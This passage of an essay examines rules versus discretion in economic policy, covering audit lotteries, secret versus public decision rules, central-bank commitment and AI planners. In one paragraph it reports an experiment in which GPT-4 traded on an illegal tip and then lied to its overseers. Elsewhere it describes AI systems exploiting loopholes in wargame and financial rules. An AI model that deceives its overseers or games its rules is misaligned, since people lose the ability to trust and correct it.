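Xu then trained the same kinds of network on the same amount of simulated data, but included rare conditions and alternative policies. This roughly halved the errors after extreme shocks. It also made errors under a new policy 10 to 280 times smaller in economies where the policy led to unfamiliar conditions, such as changes to government spending, unemployment benefits and a carbon tax did. The gain was smaller where a new policy kept the economy within a narrower range than before, because networks trained on the old policy already predicted well there.

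The benchmark is therefore evidence that a planner does better with a good theory of how people make decisions as well as past data, especially when it is considering an unusual policy. But Xu tested the networks against the same theoretical economies that produced their training data. If real households don't behave as the theory assumes, training on more simulated policies could teach a network the wrong response to each of them. Even within the benchmark, a simplified version of the theory did not eliminate the gap.

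One possible compromise is to combine simulated and real data. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains a transformer on actual economic data and millions of datasets simulated by a DSGE model whose parameters reflect the real data. The paper tests the transformer on forecasts up to 2025, but good forecasts would not show that it could predict the effects of a new policy.

Simulated households that learn from experience, like the workers in the AI Economist, can also produce data on policies that nobody has tried. They change their behaviour when a policy changes, so a planner can use them to discover unexpected responses, such as new ways to avoid tax.

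Most simulated households learn only from the rewards they receive. Given enough time under the hidden rule in Kenya, they would probably have learned to send fewer texts. Real participants sent more in their one week because they had to guess what the app was looking for. Simulated households may therefore predict how people will eventually behave better than they predict what people will do in the first weeks or months after a policy changes.

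## Whether exact and public rules invite gaming

People who have to guess a rule often respond to the wrong one, as they did in Kenya when the app hid how it calculated payments. A planner that wants its commitment to shape behaviour therefore has to tell people the rule, but they then also know what to game.

A planner can deal with this in at least four ways. The table shows how each might look for a tax office deciding which expense claims to audit.

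| Design | The tax office's rule | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and public | Audit claims above a published limit, which differs by trade and type of expense | It can treat different cases differently, and traders know where they stand |
| Simple and strict | Audit claims above one published limit, with no exceptions | It has few loopholes, and anyone can see whether the office keeps to it |
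| Secret | Audit claims above a limit that only the office knows | Traders can't aim just below a limit they don't know |
| Randomized | Audit a published share of claims, drawn by lottery | Knowing the rule doesn't help anyone avoid an audit |

### A known cutoff and a lottery

Suppose 1,000 traders have honest expenses that are spread evenly from 0 to 10,000. Each trader could add up to 1,000 in false expenses, and adding the full 1,000 would save 300 in tax. An audit always finds any false expenses, and the trader then repays the tax and pays a fine. The tax office can carry out 100 audits.

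If everyone were honest, the office could use its budget to audit every claim above 9,000. But once traders know the cutoff, the 800 with expenses below 8,000 add the full 1,000 to their claims, and the 100 with expenses between 8,000 and 9,000 add just enough to reach 9,000. The office audits none of these 900 and spends its whole budget on the 100 traders with larger claims, who knew they would be audited and claimed honestly.

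Now suppose the office draws 100 claims by lottery. A trader who adds 1,000 has a 90% chance of saving 300, which is worth 270 on average, and a 10% chance of paying the fine. Cheating is worthwhile only if the fine is below 2,700, which is nine times the tax saved.

| Audit rule | Traders who cheat | Tax lost | Fines collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim above 9,000, any fine | 900 | 255,000 | 0 |
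| Lottery, fine of 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery, fine of 1,500 | 1,000 | 270,000 | 150,000 |

The lottery stops the cheating if the fine is large enough, even though everyone knows the rule. With the smaller fine, everyone cheats and the office loses slightly more tax than under the cutoff, though the fines make up for over half of the lost tax.

A secret cutoff might work for a year or so, but an accountant with a few hundred clients would soon notice that the office had audited every claim above 9,000 and none below. With a lottery, past audits don't help anyone predict who will be drawn next. If the office learned that one trade cheated more than others, it could publish higher odds for that trade and still draw names at random within it.

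### AI that searches for loopholes

A detailed rulebook gives a capable opponent more places to look for loopholes. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered an AI program called EURISKO in a naval wargame. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, recount that it beat every human competitor by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. The organizers changed the rules after each of its three victories, but could stop it only by telling Lenat that he and his program were not welcome.

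Regulators can't exclude banks in this way. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect banks' AI systems to produce the reports that regulators require while also looking for ways around the requirements. Their example is the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's borrowing relative to its capital. An AI system might find a derivative contract that has the same economic effect as borrowing but counts differently under the ratio. They also describe a "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker needs only one weakness while the authorities have to watch the whole financial system. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) expects the authorities' disadvantage to grow because supervisors have less money and compete with private firms for the same experts.

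These are forecasts, but banks were exploiting capital rules long before they had AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, note that some of the banks with the highest reported capital before 2008 failed because that capital turned out to be illusory or insufficient. They also cite an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. Because GPT-4 broke the rule outright in this test, the result is weak evidence of how well AI finds legal loopholes.

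Regulators can also use AI to find and close gaps in their rules. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest simulating harmful behaviour that the current rules don't cover. Clayton and Coppola (2026), in *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, trained a model on investors' holdings to help predict who is vulnerable in a fire sale, when many investors have to sell at once and prices collapse. They show that such predictions improve welfare even when investors adapt to policy, because the regulator can target its interventions more precisely. This is an argument for detailed rules, since a regulator can't use the predictions under a rule that treats all investors alike. *The Political Economy of AI-Driven Financial Supervision* predicts that AI will make enforcement cheaper for supervisors but also give technologically advanced firms new ways to game the rules.

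### Brunnermeier's case for blunt rules

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) considers what would follow if AI agents in markets understood the central bank better than it understood them, which he calls *asymmetric understanding*. He presented the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, to central bankers at their annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026. The agents can train on the bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions, but the bank can't translate their decision rules into terms that people understand. Brunnermeier compares this to a 2016 match in the board game Go, in which the AI system AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake. A central bank might likewise understand traders' moves only once it had no choice but to rescue the traders.

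Being predictable is dangerous in this scenario because markets look safer when traders can foresee what the central bank will do, so traders borrow more. The financial system may then become so fragile that the bank can't raise interest rates without setting off a crisis. Large traders could create this fragility on purpose.

Brunnermeier concludes that the bank can't beat cleverer opponents by fine-tuning its rules, because a more detailed rule gives them "more surface" to exploit. He doesn't think rules written by the bank's own AI would solve the problem. They would be extremely complex formulas with many variables, updated in real time. Such rules might suit high-frequency markets, but the public couldn't understand them, so they would lose much of the value of commitment.

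Discretion remains useful when something happens that no rule covers. But Brunnermeier argues that AI agents will infer any pattern in the bank's choices, whether or not the bank has announced it. The best-equipped traders could then exploit the pattern, while people without such tools would see the choices as arbitrary and get no guidance from them.

He therefore recommends rules that are simple and strict, since a simple rule that allows exceptions would bring discretion back. He draws on a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know all the actions open to a worker. In Carroll's model, the contract that best protects the employer against the worst case pays the worker a fixed share of output.

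The tax office could apply the same idea by letting every trader deduct a flat 5,000, whatever they spent. Nobody could game this rule, because the deduction doesn't depend on what traders report. But someone with real expenses of 9,000 would pay 1,200 too much tax, and someone with none would pay 1,500 too little. Brunnermeier concedes that blunt rules in finance have a similar drawback, since they burden good and bad risks alike, and says this should be acknowledged as "a retreat".

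A simple rule can be easy to game if it has a threshold. The cutoff of 9,000 was simple, and 900 traders exploited it. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, are also simple, but Brunnermeier himself warns that AI traders could set off a halt to freeze out rivals, or take positions in advance for the reopening. The flat deduction and Carroll's contract are safer partly because they have no threshold.

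Brunnermeier calls his policy proposals speculative and says that the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He studies an extreme case so that authorities can prepare for it. He argues mostly in words and doesn't calculate how far behind a central bank would have to be before a blunt rule did better than a detailed one. Ann Saphir of Reuters reported that central bankers at the symposium were more concerned with nearer-term effects of AI. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, told Reuters that papers framing "stark alternatives" can still help the discussion.

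### Vague promises and known triggers

Central banks have often practiced *constructive ambiguity*, staying deliberately vague about whether they would rescue a bank or a market so that nobody could count on a rescue. Brunnermeier expects AI to end this, because AI agents will work out whatever the central bank tries to hold back. He writes that "the only robust ambiguity is genuine randomization within announced bounds."

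Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that central banks need constructive ambiguity, but they favour more openness. AI could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours, which may leave officials no time to deliberate. They propose that central banks lend automatically once a market indicator reaches a level announced in advance. If the central bank has publicly committed to step in when prices fall by 10%, AI traders have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that makes money only after a larger fall. The announcement alone may then prevent the crash, so the bank never has to lend. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, also argues for transparent triggers but warns that badly designed ones would encourage gaming.

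Randomizing within bounds can keep much of this benefit. Suppose a fund will fail if prices fall by more than 8%. If the central bank always steps in at exactly 8%, the fund is safe and has no reason to borrow less. If the bank instead commits to draw the trigger at random between 6% and 12%, there is a two-thirds chance that help will come too late, so the fund has a reason to borrow less. Traders still know that the bank will act by 12%, so they gain nothing by planning for a deeper crash. The drawback is that the draw will sometimes make the bank act later than it should.

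Unpredictability can also help regulators get honest answers. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a regulator could use its AI system to query banks' systems about how they would respond to a planned policy. They expect banks to game this too, for instance by claiming that a crisis will follow unless the authorities intervene. The regulator could send several banks' systems different versions of the same question, which would make it harder for any bank to prepare a misleading answer.

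### When secrecy hurts the planner

A planner that hides its rule may no longer know what people are responding to. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that sets its cutoff to allow for gaming but doesn't publish it. Applicants guess the rule from other people's results. The paper's *price of opacity* is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule.

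The earlier loan example shows how large this harm can be. Applicants there can add up to 50 points, so a published cutoff of 650 admits exactly the good risks, those with honest scores of 600 or more. Suppose the lender hides the cutoff and everyone guesses 645. Good applicants with scores from 600 to 644 raise them to 645, those from 645 to 649 do nothing, and the lender rejects them all. If scores range evenly from 500 to 700, the lender rejects half of the good applicants because they guessed 5 points too low. If everyone guesses 655 instead, the lender rejects only the good applicants from 600 to 604, who don't raise their scores because they think the cutoff is beyond their reach.

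Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the decision for a share of people more than twice the public rule's error rate. Suppose the public rule misjudges 5% of people and secrecy changes the decision for 15%. At most 5% of people can go from a wrong decision to a right one, so at least 10% go from right to wrong, and the error rate rises by at least 5 percentage points. If secrecy changes fewer decisions, it may raise or lower accuracy.

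They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each applicant had seen 4,096.

In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, real people's payments were more accurate when the rule was hidden. One likely reason is that participants didn't have to do anything to receive the right payment. But a cutoff raised to allow for gaming rejects good applicants who do nothing, so they need to know the cutoff. The Kenyan participants also had only a week to work out the hidden rule, and secret rules tend to leak eventually. In Germany, volunteers donated their own data in an attempt to reverse-engineer the company SCHUFA's secret credit score.

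Secrecy causes another problem when the planner is still learning and keeps changing its rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people know only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Each rule gets γ times the weight of the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1. In some worst cases, secrecy multiplies the planner's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, because people keep responding to rules that the planner has dropped. In others, it multiplies them by about the number of types of applicant who can make themselves look the same. People who would change nothing about themselves under a public rule may change something under a hidden one, and the planner then can't tell what they were like originally.

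These results cover planners that don't randomize, in settings where some fixed rule would judge everyone correctly. A planner that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes, even if it kept the rule secret. The harm comes from combining secrecy with frequent changes, as when a lender retrains a hidden credit score every month.

### Choosing between rules at random

A planner can also randomize the decision rule. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, analyse a planner that publishes a set of rules with a probability for each, then draws one for each person. The best such mixture is at least as accurate as the best single rule, because the planner could give that rule a probability of 1. Geary and Gouk prove that the mixture is strictly more accurate if the best single rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that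 people can't game with the same response.

For example, a lender might be able to judge applicants equally well by their savings or their call records. Suppose that a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and that faking either record costs 0.6. If the lender always uses call records, an applicant gains 0.4 by faking them. If the lender instead tosses a coin after each person applies to decide which record to use, faking one record costs 0.6 for an extra 50% chance of a loan, which is worth 0.5, and faking both costs 1.2 for a certain loan, so neither is worthwhile. The mixtures of models that make retraining stable serve a different purpose, since they don't rely on uncertainty to deter anyone.

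*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* gives an example in which a lender sees a single feature of each applicant. Half of the applicants are qualified, and the others can make themselves look qualified at a cost of half the loan's value. Any fixed rule gives the right decision for only half of all applicants. If the lender instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of everyone else, faking raises an unqualified applicant's chance of a loan from ½ to 1. That increase is worth no more than faking costs, so nobody fakes, and the lender is right 75% of the time. The lender must make the random choice only once for each person, because an unqualified applicant who could apply three times would have an 87.5% chance of getting a loan.

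But once nobody fakes, the lender can tell exactly who is unqualified and would prefer to reject them all. The same paper proves, for a single feature and simple costs, that the planner is similarly tempted under every randomized rule that beats the best fixed one. This is another case of time inconsistency. If applicants expect the lender to give in, they will fake after all. The tax office faces a similar temptation, because when its lottery succeeds, the 100 audits find nothing and skipping them would save money.

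The paper suggests giving the planner, such as a lender, less precise information instead, because withholding information from a lender is easier than making the lender ignore it. In some of the paper's examples, noisier information makes decisions more accurate overall, and equally accurate for groups that find gaming easier and groups that find it harder.

### Fairness and accountability

A hidden rule favours people who know others with useful experience. In the Prosper simulation, one applicant would have got a loan if she had left her record alone. Nearly all of her contacts had failed to get loans, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and lost the loan. A hidden rule is also hard to contest. Danielsson and Uthemann ask who is accountable when a regulator's AI system makes a decision, and how a firm can challenge a decision that the system can't explain to the firm or a judge.

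A defender of secrecy could reply that a court or an independent inspector can examine the rule in confidence. Such a review might uncover discrimination, but it wouldn't help an applicant who needs to know what to change. A lender could tell each rejected applicant what counted against them, but this would gradually reveal its rule. Secrecy is easiest to justify for signs of fraud, because honest people don't need to know about them to pass.

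The main objection to randomization is that two people with identical records can get different results, which the law may forbid. Someone who loses the draw also gets no reason except bad luck. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that regulation may limit the use of randomized rules, but suggest that the regulation may need rethinking. They point out that fixed rules can be unfair too, for instance when honest people have to game them to pass. People with identical records also have the same chance before the draw.

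These replies are more convincing for audits than for loans. A random audit may take a few hours of an honest trader's time, while a family that loses a mortgage lottery may lose a home. A lender could therefore randomize only its checks, verifying the records of one applicant in ten and rejecting anyone who faked them. Two honest applicants with the same record would then get the same decision. An official might still target a firm for an audit and claim it was chosen at random, so outsiders need a way to check that the draw was random.

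## What makes a commitment binding and when it should give way

Any announced rule, such as a promise to choose audits at random, changes people's behaviour only if they expect the planner to keep it. Economists have studied three ways to make such a promise believable. The planner may have a reputation to lose, the public may hand the decision to someone with different priorities, or the rule may allow exceptions that carry a penalty.

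### Reputation

Barro and Gordon asked when the fear of losing people's trust is enough to make a central bank follow its announced rule. In their model, people expect the bank to follow the rule if it met their expectations in the previous period. If it breaks the rule, they expect discretionary inflation for one period and then trust it again.

In the simplified inflation model without shocks, and with λ and k set to 1, a rule of zero inflation gives a loss of 1 in every period. If the bank breaks the rule while people expect zero inflation, it will choose inflation of 0.5, which reduces its loss to 0.5. In the next period, people expect inflation of 1, the bank's best choice is also 1, and the loss is 2.

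| | Loss this period | Loss next period |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 1 | 1 |
| Break the rule | 0.5 | 2 |

Breaking the rule gains the bank 0.5 now and costs it 1 later. Let δ be the weight the bank gives to the next period compared with this one. The bank keeps the rule if δ is at least 0.5. In general, the gain is λ²k²/(1 + λ) and the later cost, after weighting, is δλ²k², so a zero-inflation rule holds itself up when

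δ ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

In this model, a bank that cares more about output is easier to hold to the rule. As its concern for output grows, it gains more from a surprise, but the discretionary inflation that follows rises even faster.

When δ is too low, people won't believe a promise of zero inflation, but they may believe a less ambitious one. With δ at 0.25, for example, the lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is ⅓. That is still much better than the discretionary rate of 1.

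Barro and Gordon's own version is less favourable to reputation. In it, each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, and the gain from breaking a zero-inflation rule equals the next period's loss. A bank that discounts the future at all will therefore break the rule, so zero inflation is never credible when punishment lasts one period. The best credible rate lies between zero and the discretionary rate, and is about 5% of the discretionary rate when δ is 0.9. Barro and Gordon note that the result could differ with another cost function, as it does here.

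The length of the punishment matters too. If people never trusted the bank again after a breach, the threshold for δ in the example would fall from ½ to ⅓. But Barro and Gordon found no satisfactory way to determine how long people's distrust would last. Very long punishments are also risky when people can't tell a broken promise from bad luck, because they will sometimes punish a bank that kept its word.

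For an AI planner, δ has to include the chance that the planner will still be in use. Suppose the planner gives the next period a weight of 0.9, but there is a 50% chance that its operator will replace it before then with a new model that people will trust regardless of the old one's record. The effective weight is then 0.45, which is too low to support the rule. An AI model that will soon be replaced has little reputation to protect. This is an inference from Barro and Gordon's model, which concerns governments, and it fails if people hold the company responsible rather than the AI model. A company that expects to be lending in ten years has a reputation to lose however often it changes its software. A model trained only to minimize this month's loss has a δ of zero even if its operator keeps it for decades.

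A promise can also be useful when people only partly believe it. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) describes a planner that abandons its plans with a fixed probability known to the public. In the inflation example, if the bank promises zero inflation but chooses again with probability p, the expected loss is 2/(2 − p). At p = 0.5 the loss is 1.33, compared with 1 under full commitment and 2 under discretion, so the bank still gets two-thirds of the benefit of full commitment.

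### A planner with different priorities

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society could gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. The banker has full discretion but less desire to use it for surprise inflation. In the inflation model, this banker has a lower λ, which reduces discretionary inflation, but the banker also does less to offset shocks to output.

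The next table compares the public's expected loss when its own λ and k are 1. The best banker has a λ of about 0.31 when shocks are small and 0.53 when they are large.

| Arrangement | Small shocks (σ² = 1) | Large shocks (σ² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion with the public's own priorities | 2.5 | 4 |
| Rigid rule of zero inflation | 2 | 5 |
| Discretion with the best banker | 1.73 | 3.47 |
| Contingent rule | 1.5 | 3 |

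The best banker does better than both the rigid rule and ordinary discretion, and always gives output some weight. Rogoff proves the same in his model, where the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The contingent rule does better still, but someone has to write it down and enforce it.

Delegation helps only if changing the planner is harder than changing the policy. With AI, an operator can write the priorities into the training objective, which may be easier than finding a person of the right temperament, but the operator can also rewrite them later. A lender that retrains its model with a new objective whenever profits fall gains very little from delegation, as does a government that appoints a strict central banker and overrules her in the first slump.

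### Exceptions at a price

In a refinement of Rogoff's idea, the government appoints a conservative central banker and can dismiss her, but only at some loss to itself. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worthwhile, so inflation stays low. In an extreme slump the government would gain by dismissing her, so she gives way to avoid dismissal. A rule with an *escape clause* works similarly, since the planner may depart from the rule only by accepting some burden, such as having to win a vote in parliament.

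A commitment binds only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The table below shows what a bank gains by departing from a zero-inflation rule in the inflation model, with λ and k set to 1.

| Situation | Gain from departing | If departing costs 1 | If departing costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock, people expect zero inflation | 0.5 | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| No shock, people expect inflation of 1 | 2 | Departs | Keeps the rule |
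| Output falls by 2, people expect zero inflation | 4.5 | Departs | Departs |

If the penalty for breaking the rule is 1, the outcome in a year without a shock depends on what people expect. If they expect zero inflation, the bank keeps the rule. If they expect inflation of 1, keeping the rule would cause a recession, so the bank breaks it and chooses inflation of 1, as they expected. A penalty of 2.5 prevents this second outcome but still lets the bank respond to the slump. If slumps that bad are common, though, people will come to expect some inflation even in good years, and the penalty has to rise again.

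### Devices for AI planners

The operator of an AI planner can freeze a version of the model, announce in advance when the model will be updated, publish the code or submit to an outside audit. Each measure restrains the operator only if someone else can enforce it or at least notice a breach. The cases in the table mostly involve conventional statistical formulas or rules about using software, but the same problem arises with newer AI systems.

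| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | A case in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | The model in force, whatever people do in response | Whoever controls deployment | Old FICO scores for US home loans |
| Announced update dates | The model between two dates | The operator, unless a law or contract sets the timetable | Medicare payments to private insurers |
| Published code | Nothing by itself, but outsiders may notice changes | The operator, by running different code | Medicare's formula and, in part, Twitter's recommendations |
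| Outside audit | Whatever the auditor has the right to check | Whoever hires the auditor or sets the terms | Automated hiring tools in New York City |

A commitment to keep a model fixed is most convincing when the operator can't change the model alone. For nearly two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of US home loans, required the same versions of the FICO credit score, although newer ones were available. A lender that wanted to sell them its loans couldn't switch by itself. Fannie and Freddie's regulator could end the arrangement, and it approved two newer scores in 2022. Keeping the same versions for so long presumably gave borrowers more time to learn what raised their scores.

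Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays private insurers using a formula that predicts each member's costs, partly from recorded diagnoses, so insurers gain by recording more of them. Each spring, on a timetable set by law, the agency that runs Medicare publishes the formula for the following year. It also publishes the code. The agency phased in a new version over three years from 2024, so insurers knew in advance when the old version's weights would stop counting. But the law lets the agency choose new weights for a later year.

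Published code is a weaker commitment when important parts are missing. Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023 but withheld the trained weights and the training data. Outsiders could see how the company had built the system, but they couldn't reproduce its recommendations or tell whether the company had changed the live version the next day. An operator can partly solve this by publishing a *hash* of the model, a short string computed from the model file that almost certainly changes if the file does. A matching hash doesn't prove that the operator uses that file to make its decisions, so an auditor has to test the live system too.

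Audits may also fail to check whether the operator keeps its promises. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit in the past year. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so an employer could pass it and still change its hiring rule every week.

A better audit would strengthen enforcement through reputation as well as through the law. Borrowers who can't see a lender's scoring rule can't punish the lender for breaking a promise about it. If an auditor reports the breach, borrowers can at least take their business elsewhere. The advertiser's test-and-opt-out algorithm relies on a similar threat to leave.

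### What a planner gains by choosing again

A binding commitment is harmful when its designers failed to foresee something important. Kocherlakota (2017) argues in *Rules versus Discretion* that this happened at the US Federal Reserve in 2009 and 2010. In his account, the committee that sets interest rates aimed for a slow recovery from the financial crisis, largely because the Taylor rule influenced its judgment too much. The committee had never bound itself to the rule, but its members saw it as a good description of how they had set rates before 2007. Past practice can therefore constrain a planner even without a promise.

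Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Fed, also shows in a model that society should give a central bank discretion if its bias towards inflation is small enough. In the simplified inflation model, too, discretion beats a rigid rule when shocks are large compared with the extra output the bank wants. John Taylor, who devised the Taylor rule, quickly criticised Kocherlakota's argument, according to Brookings' *On the merits of monetary policy rules*. Much depends on how large the bias is. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, find that discretion greatly reduces welfare, compared with inflation targeting, in a standard model where prices adjust slowly.

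Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compare a central bank that fixes its interest rates for several quarters with one that recalculates them each quarter. If the bank knows how the economy works, recalculating never raises its expected loss, because the bank could always keep the rates it had already planned.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of this quarter's shock to output carries over to the next quarter, when a new shock also arrives. Both shocks have a variance of 1, the bank can offset any carry-over it sees in time, and its loss is the square of next quarter's output gap. A bank that fixed its interest rate before the first shock has an expected loss of 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. A bank that waits until after that shock can cancel the carry-over, so its expected loss is 1. The two banks set the same interest rate on average. Kitagawa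 and Martinalli prove that this holds generally in their setting when the bank knows the effects of its policy.

The gain comes without the usual drawback of discretion because Kitagawa and Martinalli's setting rules out time inconsistency. The bank acts through surprises, and people don't change their behaviour in expectation of its future choices. They also study a bank that announces its path in advance to influence expectations. This bank would be tempted to abandon its plan, a problem the paper mostly leaves for future work.

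In the numerical example, the bank could achieve the same gain with a contingent rule by promising in advance to offset 80% of whatever shock occurred. Such a rule is harder to write when the bank doesn't know how strongly its policy works. The best rule then has to specify how the bank will update its estimates, and today's interest rate affects how much it will learn. An operator could commit to a learning procedure instead of a fixed model, but few outsiders could check whether it had followed the procedure.

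### Single decisions

In *Practical Policy Evaluation*, Kocherlakota (2018) raises a different objection to the focus on rules. Policymakers rarely choose a regime and usually face one decision in a long series, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point. For such decisions, he argues, they don't need an elaborate theory of how people form expectations and can instead estimate from past data which choices led to good results.

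The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the policymaker's goals vary in ways that people can't observe. People can then attribute any choice, however unusual, to a temporary change in those goals, so they have no reason to revise their beliefs about how the policymaker will act in future. Second, some of this variation is unrelated to the economy except through its effect on policy. Past choices then work like experiments, because the policymaker sometimes chose differently in similar conditions.

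Both assumptions could fail for an AI planner. If the operator publishes the code and the objective, people know the planner's goals, so they can infer from an unusual decision that something has changed. And if the model always makes the same choice in the same conditions, its operator would have to vary its decisions at random to create experiments, as in the trial deployments that some methods use to find a better model.

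Even when its assumptions hold, the method, like retraining, finds only the best choice given what people already expect. Kocherlakota takes discretion as given and doesn't claim that it beats commitment. He cites a model by Cho, Sargent and Williams in which a central bank repeatedly fits a regression to all its past data. If the bank weights those data equally, the only equilibrium is the one that discretion produces.

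### Changes too small to notice

Another argument for flexibility is that people may not notice a small change of policy, in which case the Lucas critique won't apply to it. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, call a change modest if it doesn't significantly shift people's beliefs about the policy regime. They find that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that a simple linear model can reliably predict their effects, which can still be large enough to matter.

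However, Leeper and Zha find that a small but persistent change is more likely to make a linear model fail than a large but brief one. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a planner's weekly departures from its usual policy average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A departure of at least 2 in either direction happens about once every twenty weeks, so a single one is unremarkable. But if the planner departs by 0.5 in the same direction every week for a year, the average for the year is 3.6 standard errors from zero, and anyone who keeps records will conclude that the policy has changed.

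This is a problem for AI systems that retrain often. Each update may be tiny, but a hundred updates in the same direction amount to a new policy, which a planner will miss if it evaluates them one at a time. If the other side also uses AI, as Brunnermeier expects of traders, it will probably notice the change sooner. The argument also concerns only beliefs about future policy, but borrowers just below a loan cutoff may respond to a one-point change the same day, whatever they think the lender will do next year.

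Kitagawa and Martinalli give an example of a change that nobody could overlook. Using data up to the end of 2005, they calculated what interest rates the Federal Reserve should have set in 2006 and 2007 if it acted through surprises. A method that treats the estimated effects of policy as exact would have raised the rate from about 4% to 15.2% by the second quarter of 2006. A method that allows for uncertainty gave a smoother, more moderate path that was still well above the actual one. Both paths need large surprises quarter after quarter, and Kitagawa and Martinalli doubt that people would keep being surprised. Adding a penalty for abrupt changes brought both paths much closer to the actual one.

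### Rigid budgets and rules that bend

Britain's rules on government borrowing show how rigid commitments can do harm. In evidence to the UK Parliament in December 2025, the economist Aditya Goenka argued that the rules are too tight and depend too much on forecasts. One rule requires the government's current budget to be in balance or surplus by 2029–30, and compliance depends on official forecasts for that year. A small revision to expected growth can therefore force the government to find more money, even though its actual budget has not yet changed.

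Such a rule can also make a recession worse. In a recession, tax receipts fall and welfare spending rises, so the government has to raise taxes or cut spending while the economy is weak. People who expect this may spend less beforehand. That reduces tax receipts, and the tax rise they feared becomes necessary even if the economy was sound to begin with.

Goenka tested part of this argument with an index of how often the media mentioned fiscal rules and related terms between 2015 and 2025. Since 2024, government debt markets have been calmer when coverage was higher. But a one-point rise in the index was also associated with weaker consumer confidence and annual retail sales growth about one percentage point lower. The index had no significant link with GDP. These correlations are weak evidence that the rules themselves reduced consumer spending, because newspapers probably write more about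 fiscal rules when the public finances are already in trouble.

The rules have also been rigid but short-lived. Goenka counts ten sets since 1997, nine of them introduced after 2008. A government that can replace its rule every few years gains little credibility from it, but still has to make awkward cuts to satisfy the current version.

Goenka proposes keeping rules but allowing exceptions for large shocks, with triggers written down in advance and independent oversight. He also proposes basing tests on a range of forecasts or an average over several years. This would answer much of the objection to rigid rules, just as the contingent rule in the inflation model offsets shocks without adding inflation. Similarly, a lender could freeze its credit model for a year but allow an early update if defaults rise above a published level and an outside body confirms the figures.

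No list of triggers will cover everything. Walsh (2017), in *The Challenges with Rules-Based Policy Implementation*, distinguishes strict regimes from flexible ones, which let a central bank deviate from its reference rule. He works out when the bank should deviate, and notes that some variables don't fit into a rule, such as the economy's long-run equilibrium interest rate. For an AI lender, the missing variable might be a new kind of fraud. The operator should be able to change the model the same day, but the rules could require it to tell the auditor at once, publish its reasons later and restore the old model after a month unless the auditor agrees to keep the change.
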